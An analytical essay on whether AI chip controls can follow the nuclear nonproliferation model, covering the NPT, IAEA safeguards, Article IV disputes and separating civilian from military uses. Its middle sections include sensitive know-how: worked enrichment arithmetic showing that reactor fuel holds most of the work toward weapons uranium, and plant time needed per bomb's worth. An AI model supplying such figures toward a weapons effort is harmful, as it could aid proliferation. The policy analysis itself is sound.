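# Separating civilian benefit from military capability in nuclear technology and AI

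## The peaceful-use promise in nuclear policy and the question it raises for AI

Nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states, has long rested on the peaceful-use bargain. A state renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspection, and in return it keeps access to civilian nuclear technology, such as power reactors and medical isotopes. The main legal form of this bargain is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Artificial intelligence has no such treaty, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people who want firmer international rules for AI often use the nuclear rules as a model. Their critics reply that the model does not carry over, because the same chip can serve both civilian and military purposes, and a country cannot be given one use without the other.

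Nuclear power stations and bombs both run on fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits in two, releasing energy and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. Reactor operators keep this chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes one more on average, and the heat makes steam for a turbine. Bomb designers want the reaction to grow exponentially. If every fission causes two more, about 80 doublings will split all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 in about a millionth of a second.

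Fissile material, such as uranium-235 or plutonium, is material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel while the reactor runs, and a separate plant can extract it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argued in the magazine Asterisk that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the limiting factor for anyone who wants a bomb, so the plants that make them need special scrutiny.

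### From Atoms for Peace to the NPT

The offer to share civilian nuclear technology goes back to 8 December 1953, when US President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the United Nations General Assembly. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb four years earlier. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) conceded that the American monopoly was gone and that other states, "possibly all others", would eventually gain the knowledge. He proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allot it to peaceful work in agriculture, medicine and other fields, and especially to supplying electricity to parts of the world that lacked it.

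Generosity was only part of the motive for Eisenhower's plan. According to the lecture notes in NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the United States had far more fissile material than the Soviet Union, so contributions to a common pool would slow the growth of the Soviet arsenal and leave the American lead intact. The plan also spared both countries intrusive inspections on their own soil. Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's choice to run the US Atomic Energy Commission, worked out a way to protect the pool by diluting the material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker of it to make one bomb. Neither man had made any comparable provision for the plutonium that the recipients' own reactors would produce. Soviet officials raised this problem when private talks opened in Moscow in March 1954. Later, as governments negotiated the agency's founding statute,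 the American delegate proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors surrender their used fuel to the agency for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and the United States gave way.

Eighty-one nations approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). Article II gives the agency two tasks, which the IAEA's *History* describes as promoting the atom and controlling it. The agency is to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. It checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through accounting and inspections, known as safeguards.

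A statute of this kind did not require any state to give up nuclear weapons. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain them by the 1970s. Robichaud's Asterisk essay describes what followed as a tacit partnership between Washington and Moscow to limit the spread, with serious negotiations starting in 1965. Governments began signing the NPT on 1 July 1968.

The treaty sorts its members into two classes. In the text that the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five articles carry the main obligations:

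- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- Article II: the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or to seek help in making them.
- Article III: the non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Exporters may supply them with fissile material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, only where safeguards apply. The inspections are to avoid hampering economic or technological development.
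- Article IV: all parties keep an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy peacefully, on equal terms, so long as they respect the first two articles. They also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
- Article VI: all parties, the five included, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. The article contains no deadline.

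Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the promise of peaceful use, and governments have long disputed how much it covers. The preamble, which is worded more broadly, states that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, including by-products of weapons research, should be available to every party. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

Robichaud counts 191 states in the treaty and nine countries with nuclear weapons. He attributes the small number of nuclear-armed countries to four causes: security guarantees from the great powers, export controls and inspections, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb. Peaceful use is one of the treaty's three pillars, alongside nonproliferation and disarmament, but he does not list it among the causes. The small number is therefore weak evidence about how much the peaceful-use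 promise contributed.

### Chips, training and weights

People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually treat specialised chips as the equivalent of fissile material. The most common of these chips is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which can perform far more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines the GPU by this ability and by its use in both training and running AI models. Compute is the processing power that such chips supply.

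Training creates a model from data. A language model, for instance, guesses the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. The training software measures how wrong each batch of guesses was and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve the next guesses. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips calculate an answer from a question and the weights. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Inference takes much less compute for any single answer, but every question requires it, so a popular service may occupy a great many chips for as long as it runs.

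A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish it for anyone to download, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that these models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how open weights help countries without AI chips, which can download smaller versions of models trained elsewhere, run them on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs. The ability to adapt a model also lets users remove its safety restrictions.

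Compute is an economic good because companies pay for it and use it to produce things. The same chips in a data centre can handle customer service, medical images and software, or sift satellite photographs for targets and look for weaknesses in another country's networks, which is why governments also call compute a strategic capability. In its AI strategy of July 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government wrote that advanced compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities" and concluded that the United States should deny it to foreign adversaries. In the same plan, the government committed to exporting American AI, including hardware, to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. US policy has since pursued both aims. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final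 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), extends licensing to data centres abroad that rent out significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), on the risks of comparing AI to nuclear technology, Rebecca Gibbons finds the comparison everywhere in government rhetoric and policy debate. Gibbons also notes that advocates of AI governance have looked to both the NPT and the IAEA for lessons. Some proposals follow the nuclear model closely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets the goal of treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Haydn Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), sees the American chip controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes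 building a formal agreement on them. He argues that chips may even be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Others think the comparison is mistaken. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects mainly that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. The disagreement has also reached diplomacy. In July 2026 an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?*, responded to a remark in the American press that Washington regards advanced AI as nuclear weapons, to be guarded, while Beijing regards it as nuclear energy, to be shared and sold. The editorial embraced the second description and condemned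 American chip controls as an attempt at monopoly. Its publisher has an obvious interest in the matter, but the two labels do match the two sides of the peaceful-use bargain. The editorial treats the choice between them as a matter of attitude, whereas critics of the nuclear model make the stronger claim that the technology leaves no such choice.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the objection to carrying nuclear-style restrictions over to AI runs as follows.

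1. States can separate the civilian uses of nuclear technology from the military ones.
2. They cannot separate the civilian uses of compute from the military ones.
3. A supplier that denies a country compute therefore denies it the economic benefit of AI as well.
4. Exclusion therefore costs a country far more in AI than in nuclear technology.
5. Exclusion from AI is therefore harder to justify.

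Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024) state the first two steps clearly in *AI and the A-bomb*. They note one fortunate similarity, that bombs and advanced models both depend on scarce physical inputs (fissile material and chips, respectively), but think the cases otherwise differ. Civil and military nuclear programmes are sharply distinct, they write, because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and those two processes have no peaceful purpose. They point to the nearly fifty countries with which the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements, which receive fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type, and agree not to enrich. They find no equivalent for AI, where "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems." A system that helps chemists to synthesise new drugs could help a terrorist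 to make a neurotoxin, and a tool for writing business emails in bulk could write disinformation just as quickly.

Klyman and Piliero's second claim is about AI systems, however, while step 2 is about compute. A supplier might be unable to tell a harmful model from a harmless one but still be able to see who is using a large cluster of chips, and for what. They themselves single out compute as the one part of AI that governments can control. Robichaud makes a claim closer to step 2 in Asterisk, writing that observers can locate the big clusters but have difficulty telling whether the owners are using them for good or harmful purposes. Klyman and Piliero also do not go on to steps 3, 4 and 5. They conclude that governments should put most of their effort into norms of behaviour, such as limits on AI in influence operations, and less into restricting the technology.

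Each step can be tested separately, using different evidence. Whether states can separate civilian from military nuclear uses depends on physics, the design of fuel plants and the record of inspections. For compute, the question is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. This is easy to confuse with integration, which is how widely a technology is used across an economy and a military. A widely used technology could still have military versions that any inspector would recognise, while a rare one could have military and civilian uses that are impossible to tell apart. The term "general-purpose" mainly describes integration, so it does not establish step 2 on its own.

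Step 3, that denying compute denies the economic benefit, follows from step 2 only if a country must control the chips it uses to benefit from AI. A country can get some of the benefit without such chips by renting a finished service from abroad or by running downloaded open weights on older machines, though how much is an empirical question.

The comparison in step 4 requires an estimate of each technology's exclusion cost, which is what a country loses by being denied the technology, after it has turned to the best substitute. If a country without reactors burns gas instead, its exclusion cost is the extra money it pays for power, plus the added pollution and dependence on fuel imports. The full value of its electricity is not included, because the country still has electricity. Likewise, the estimate for a country without the best chips should account for its substitutes, which may include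 slower chips, domestic chips or foreign services.

Step 5 moves from how much is lost through exclusion to whether anyone may impose it, and measuring the loss cannot settle that question by itself. A supporter of chip controls might grant that exclusion from AI causes large losses but answer that it averts a proportionately greater danger. An opponent might abandon step 1, conceding that the nuclear separation never worked well, and still call the chip controls unjust because non-nuclear-weapon states received a promise in exchange for what they gave up, while the countries cut off from chips have received none.

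## Where the line between reactor fuel and bomb material lies

American officials tried to separate civilian uses of nuclear technology from military ones before any country had a nuclear power station. In the winter of 1945–46 Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the federal utility that had supplied electricity to the wartime bomb programme, led its board of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the main author of their findings. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the findings became known, was published by the State Department in March 1946. The report is a useful first test of the claim that states can separate the two uses, because the consultants looked for a physical distinction that would hold whatever a government intended.

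*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that control was feasible because atomic energy depended so heavily on one element, uranium. An early chapter explains that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can also yield explosive material, but only with uranium to start the process. According to the report, protection would have been vastly more difficult if engineers could have drawn atomic energy from clay or iron.

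### The division of 1946

The consultants thought that an agency with a monopoly over everything nuclear would be hard to live under, and that resentment of it might erode support for the whole scheme. They therefore proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international authority and leaving the safe ones open to governments and companies. They considered an activity safe if, with minimal supervision, it physically could not contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators wanted. An activity was dangerous if the installation, as built or after subtle alterations, solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. A uranium mine was therefore dangerous, even though a country with only a mine would be far from having a bomb.

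They put the prospecting, mining and refining of uranium on the dangerous side, along with enrichment by any known method, reactors for making plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. They counted radioactive tracers for medicine and science and small research reactors as safe. They also counted large power reactors as safe, provided the fuel was "denatured", though they called this case more marginal.

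Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for explosives but leaves it usable as fuel. Because isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, removing the denaturant requires an isotope-separation plant. The consultants considered an installation safe if its material was both denatured and too scarce for a bomb, provided that it did not itself make large amounts of usable material. If the material was only denatured or only scarce, the installation might still be safe under some supervision. They estimated that a government that diverted the fuel of one denatured power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

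In this scheme, the safe reactors would get their fuel from the dangerous plants, mainly plutonium-producing reactors that would also generate power. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so about half of atomic power would remain an international monopoly. They acknowledged that only parts of an atomic energy programme could be designed to rule out weapons material regardless of the operators' motives, and that those parts depended on dangerous work elsewhere. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that a control agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence.

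Within two weeks of the release of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, qualified the hope placed in denaturing. The public had misunderstood the report, and in a press release that the State Department (1946) issued on 9 April, the scientists wrote that a system based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety. They estimated that building plants to reverse it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plants already existed. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, they thought it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay.

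No one ever ran the nuclear industry this way. Bernard Baruch presented an amended version of the scheme to the United Nations in June 1946, and, as Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, the negotiators recorded a stalemate in May 1948. The present system is the arrangement the consultants had expected to fail. It lets states enrich uranium, separate plutonium and hold stocks of both bomb materials, and relies on inspection to keep them honest, according to NuclearPolicy101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021).

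### How much protection dilution gives

Denaturing uranium means diluting it with uranium-238, the isotope that makes up most of natural uranium. This has had some success in practice. Under the agreement often called Megatons to Megawatts, Russia diluted uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to American utilities. According to *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, this military material made up half of the uranium used for electricity in the United States up to 2013, when the last shipment left.

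How easily a state could reverse the dilution is a question of arithmetic. An enrichment plant splits a stream of uranium, the feed, into a product that is richer in uranium-235 and a remainder, called tails, that is poorer. Let F, P and W stand for the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and xF, xP and xW for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, which gives two equations, and the separative work S follows from a third:

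- F = P + W
- F·xF = P·xP + W·xW
- S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a stream approaches purity in either one, so S measures how far the plant has separated them. According to MIT's class handout *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), S is proportional to the total flow of material through an ideal chain of separating machines, and therefore to the energy and capital required.

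Making one kilogram of product at 90% from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails at 0.3%, requires F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails, according to the two balance equations. V is 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed, so the separative work is 1.7578 + (217.25 × 5.7713) − (218.25 × 4.8689), or about 193 SWU.

If the operator pauses at 4.5%, an ordinary enrichment level for reactor fuel, each kilogram has taken 6.23 SWU to produce. Making the final kilogram at 90% requires 21.4 kg of this fuel, which has already taken 133 SWU. The following table gives the same calculation for other stopping points.

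| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90% | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 133 SWU | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 1.0 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 4.5% takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, even though the concentration is only a twentieth as high. By that point the plant has discarded nine-tenths of the material, so the later stages have very little left to process. The concentration of uranium-235 left in the tails hardly affects this result. If an operator lowers it to 0.2%, the plant uses less uranium and more work, and the share of work done by 4.5% is 71%.

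The table can also be read backwards. If a government dilutes one kilogram of weapons uranium to 4.5% with 0.3% tails, it gets 21.4 kg of reactor fuel. Recovering the original kilogram takes about 60 SWU, so dilution undoes less than a third of the original enrichment work. Much as the twelve scientists warned, dilution is rather poor protection against anyone who has an enrichment plant, though it works well against those who don't.

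Enrichment plants have also changed since 1946. Operators then used gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through porous barriers in enormous buildings that nobody expected to hide. All operating plants now use centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes in which the heavier isotope drifts outwards. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* reports that diffusion consumed about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and that modern centrifuges need about 50. Centrifuge plants are also economic on a smaller scale. Both changes make a secret plant easier to build and harder to find, so the delay that denaturing provides is less dependable than it was.

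In another respect, the 1946 division was too pessimistic. The consultants thought uranium was very scarce and expected power reactors to depend on plutonium, so they classed half of all atomic power as dangerous. Uranium proved to be about as common as tin. A centrifuge plant uses about 6 million kilowatt-hours to enrich a year's fuel for a large reactor, which then generates about 8 billion. The dangerous part of the industry is now a small number of fuel plants, rather than the half that the consultants expected, and a supplier can keep those plants at home while exporting reactors.

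### Counting a fuel plant's output in bombs

The IAEA's unit for comparing fuel with bombs is the significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the agency's definition: the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount allows for processing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which the agency defines as uranium enriched to 20% or above. Below 20%, it rises to 75 kg of uranium-235 because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb.

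One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. At 193 SWU per kilogram, producing that much requires about 5,360 SWU.

A large reactor, with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts, needs roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. The World Nuclear Association gives 24.3 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5% for a typical existing reactor running continuously, which comes to about 22 tonnes at a more realistic 90% of full output. For newer designs, it gives just under 17 tonnes at 5%. At 6.23 SWU per kilogram, producing 20 tonnes at 4.5% takes about 124,600 SWU. An enrichment plant with that annual capacity, built to supply a single power station, could instead produce about 23 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year, or 26 using the World Nuclear Association's estimate of 140,000 SWU per reactor.

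These figures assume an ideal plant. A real operator would lose time rearranging the machines, and a plant laid out for reactor fuel would not immediately reach its full rate at 90% enrichment. Even so, one significant quantity a year takes only about 4% of the plant's capacity, so an enrichment programme far too small to keep one power station running can still be large enough for a weapons programme. If the owner starts from a stock of fuel enriched to 4.5%, a significant quantity takes about 1,660 SWU, or five days of this plant's theoretical capacity, compared with 16 days from natural uranium.

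Some new reactor designs would narrow the gap again. They use high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. This stays under the IAEA's threshold, but enriching uranium to the upper end of the range takes 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has raised proliferation concerns about such fuel in an article that Moore discusses.

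IAEA safeguards aim for what the agency calls timely detection, which means inspecting often enough that a state cannot remove a significant quantity of nuclear material and make it into bomb components before anyone notices. The interval between inspections therefore depends on how long the conversion would take, and for plutonium outside used fuel the goal is one month. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group gave the agency its numbers in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

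Cost has helped keep the IAEA's thresholds where they are. The agency uses 8 kg of plutonium, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Moore observes that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of funds. The count of 23 significant quantities therefore depends on the IAEA's convention, and a stricter convention would give a larger number of bombs from the same plant.

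In 1946 the consultants had asked for something more demanding, danger signals that "flash early enough" for other states to act. Inspectors can reasonably be expected to give that much warning about a reactor, but much less so about a stock of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which a prepared state could put into a weapon within days or even hours, according to NuclearPolicy101. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can establish that its owner is making reactor fuel today, but the owner could still expel them and make bomb material.

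### Whether reactors spoil their own plutonium

A large reactor also makes plutonium, because some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons. The World Nuclear Association's *Plutonium* puts the amount at up to 290 kg in a year's used fuel, or 36 significant quantities. In 1946 there was some hope that this plutonium would leave the reactor already denatured. Plutonium-239 is the most useful isotope for weapons, but more of it turns into plutonium-240 and heavier isotopes the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Plutonium-240 releases neutrons spontaneously, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion.

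The US government grades plutonium by its plutonium-240 content. Weapons-grade material contains no more than 7%, reactor-grade contains 19% or more, and fuel-grade falls in between. Ordinary power reactors produce reactor-grade plutonium, typically with about 25% plutonium-240. Specialists have argued for decades over whether reactor-grade plutonium is suitable for bombs.

The nuclear industry has tended to play down the danger. The World Nuclear Association calls reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable" for a bomb, but accepts further down the same page that there is "no uncertainty" that such material can be made to explode. Pellaud (2002) is more careful, arguing in *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* that plutonium from light-water reactors is not easily used in explosives and is practically useless for them after a second pass through a reactor.

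The US Department of Energy disagreed in a January 1997 assessment, reproduced in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Reactor-Grade & Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*. It concluded that every grade of plutonium can be used to make a weapon except nearly pure plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat. Even if the chain reaction began at the worst possible moment, a simple first-generation device would yield one or a few kilotons, and a one-kiloton bomb has about a third of the destructive radius of the Hiroshima bomb. An advanced nuclear-weapon state could use reactor-grade plutonium to make weapons broadly comparable to its normal ones.

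Both sides cite an American test of 1962. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes it as a successful explosion of less than 20 kilotons that used reactor-grade plutonium from Britain. The department did not disclose the plutonium's isotopic composition. *Plutonium Isotopics*, from the Australian Safeguards Office, notes that in 1962 "reactor-grade" covered anything above 7% plutonium-240, and reports suggestions that the material would now count as fuel-grade. The test is therefore weaker evidence than its official description implies. However, the 1997 assessment does not depend on the test, and the Australian office did not argue that reactor-grade plutonium was unusable in weapons.

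Every state that has built plutonium bombs has chosen weapons-grade material, and in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. This shows that states with a choice strongly preferred weapons-grade material, but it is poor evidence of what a government would do if it had only reactor-grade plutonium. The IAEA has taken the cautious view and applies similar safeguards to all plutonium, except material that is at least 80% plutonium-238.

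Power reactors sometimes produce weapons-grade plutonium. When fuel rods leaked at the Dresden-2 reactor in the United States in the early 1970s, the utility had to discharge the whole first core early, and the few hundred kilograms of plutonium in it were 89–95% plutonium-239. *Plutonium Isotopics* gives this as an example of a utility making weapons-grade plutonium inadvertently. Britain deliberately used its Calder Hall and Chapelcross stations, which opened in 1956 and 1958, both to generate commercial electricity and to make plutonium for its weapons. Fast breeder reactors, intended as a civilian source of new fuel, produce plutonium well within the weapons range in the uranium "blanket" around the core.

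The breeder problem has revived some interest in denaturing. The Australian office proposed that reprocessing plants handle blanket material together with ordinary used fuel, so that the purer plutonium never came out on its own, and Japan had committed in principle to this kind of blending. Blending makes the output less attractive to a weapons designer, but if the 1997 assessment is right, the plutonium could still be used in a bomb.

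The radioactivity of used fuel is a better barrier. Workers must handle fuel just removed from a reactor remotely, behind heavy shielding, and a state that wants the plutonium has to build a reprocessing plant that can do this. The barrier is strongest for fuel that has spent the normal three years or so in the reactor. The Australian office warned that a much smaller plant might be enough for lightly used fuel that has cooled for a long time, and that inspectors could find such a plant extremely difficult to detect.

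### What a country can have without the means to make a bomb

A power reactor that runs on imported fuel is largely separable from a weapons programme. Its owner receives uranium that cannot explode and ends up with plutonium locked in used fuel. Making bomb material from either requires another, distinctive kind of plant, to enrich the uranium or extract the plutonium. Light-water reactors provide a further practical safeguard because the operator must shut one down to remove fuel, and an unusually early shutdown is easy to notice. Canadian-designed reactors that burn natural uranium do not need enriched fuel, but the operator can replace fuel while the reactor is running, which makes it easier to remove fuel early.

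The separation is incomplete. The reactor that the 1946 consultants were willing to call safe contained no additional uranium in which new plutonium could form, and no ordinary power reactor today meets that description. A country with a store of fresh fuel could also make do with a secret enrichment plant less than a third the size it would need if it started from natural uranium. Reactors that depend on imported fuel can be separated from weapons capability, assuming inspectors can find hidden fuel plants.

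The civilian and military capabilities of a fuel-making plant cannot be separated. The machines that enrich uranium to 4.5% can enrich it to 90%, and a reprocessing plant produces plutonium whether its customer wants fuel or weapons. The use depends on the owner's decision, which the consultants had hoped not to rely on. Governments have therefore resorted to controlling who owns and understands the machinery. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands share the enrichment company Urenco. The French-based Eurodif had five national owners, including Iran, but only France had access to the technology. The World Nuclear Association notes that shared ownership at least brings a level of international scrutiny that is unlikely in a purely national plant. These arrangements are a much weaker version of the monopoly proposed in 1946. Whether a state has a right to refuse them and enrich uranium for itself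 is a legal question.

Reprocessing does have a peaceful purpose, contrary to Klyman and Piliero's statement that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have none. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation names China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries that have recovered fuel by reprocessing, and about 40 European reactors are licensed to burn the resulting mixture of plutonium and uranium. The practice may not be worth the trouble. In January 2025 the British government decided to bury its civil plutonium instead of turning it into fuel, and declared civil plutonium stocks worldwide stood at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, or some 47,000 significant quantities. Because the peaceful purpose is real, it can serve as cover for weapons work. According to the Center, India obtained a reprocessing facility under its civilian breeder programme and then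 used it for weapons.

Bomb-grade uranium has a few uses outside bombs. The High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee runs on uranium enriched to about 93%, and the United States uses the reactor to make plutonium-238, which powers spacecraft that travel too far from the Sun to rely on solar power. American and British submarines also run on uranium enriched above 90%. Naval propulsion is a military use but not an explosive one, and the standard safeguards agreement allows a state to withdraw material from inspection for it. French submarines use low-enriched fuel, so high enrichment in submarines is more an engineering preference than a necessity.

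Klyman and Piliero are more convincing on the narrower point that a power station can run without either process. The problem for step 1 is ordinary commercial enrichment. Most of the roughly 500 power reactors operating or under construction need it, its peaceful purpose is beyond dispute, and it accounts for more than two-thirds of the work of making bomb material. A country can keep its civilian programme clearly separate from a military one if it lets someone else do the enrichment, but the separation then depends on the terms suppliers will offer.

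## What Article IV promised, what suppliers gave, and whether it spread weapons

If a country can keep its reactors separate from bomb-making only by letting others make its fuel, it matters a great deal whether it has the right to make the fuel itself. Governments on both sides of that question cite Article IV of the NPT. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". In the second, parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange", and those able to do so are asked to help develop peaceful applications, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states.

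Neither paragraph of Article IV mentions enrichment, reprocessing or fuel. That leaves room for dispute about whether a non-nuclear-weapon state may build a fuel plant with its own resources, and about whether anyone who has the technology must supply it. Diplomats often treat these two questions as one.

### The right to make fuel

The law professor Daniel Joyner defended a broad reading of Article IV in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He argued that peaceful use and disarmament carry the same legal weight as nonproliferation, because the treaty would not exist without the articles on them. He also relied on the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 international judgment, that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The NPT does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, so on this view any party may do both. Joyner also held that suppliers act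 illegally when they attach conditions to nuclear exports.

Christopher Ford, who had presented the American position at the treaty's 2005 review conference, answered him in a talk published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Ford called the book the best legal case yet made for its conclusions but rejected most of them. By his account, American diplomats coined the phrase "three pillars" only in the 1980s, to draw attention away from disarmament. The Irish resolution of 1961, from which the treaty descends, led directly only to Articles I and II, and the negotiating committee's mandate from the UN General Assembly did not mention peaceful use. Ford granted that there might have been no treaty without Article IV. But he argued that negotiators also agree to hollow phrases so that a delegation that has lost an important point can go home with something, which means a clause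 can be necessary for agreement and still oblige nobody to do much.

Ford thought the Lotus principle was Joyner's best argument, but replied that states had waived part of their freedom by signing, since they accepted that their nuclear activities must conform with Articles I and II. He added that Article IV's first paragraph refers to producing energy, which need not include producing fuel. From the negotiations he cited a failed Mexican proposal for a right to use nuclear energy "in any manner", and a remark by Burma's representative that renouncing weapons "would in effect mean forgoing the production of fissionable material". Ford claimed only that one could reasonably read the right as covering only technology that inspectors can adequately safeguard, and accepted that some lawyers might disagree.

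The American nonproliferation specialists Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) are more categorical in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. They report that diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries wanted the treaty to exclude fuel-making because they saw it as the activity the treaty was meant to prevent. Other negotiators assured them that the subject would come up later, but it never did. Some governments demanded an explicit right to the entire fuel cycle and also failed. Sokolski and Squassoni's underlying worry is that any country making nuclear fuel could have bombs within weeks or months, too quickly for inspection to prevent it. They acknowledge that officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama accepted that Iran had a right to enrich, but they regard this as a mistake.

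The negotiating record also contains evidence against their conclusion. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) reports that American officials told other governments during the talks that the treaty would not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling it if both the process and the product were under IAEA safeguards. The Johnson administration told the US Senate the same thing in 1968. Mark Goodman, who spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the State Department, considers these statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union chaired the negotiations and drafted the text together.

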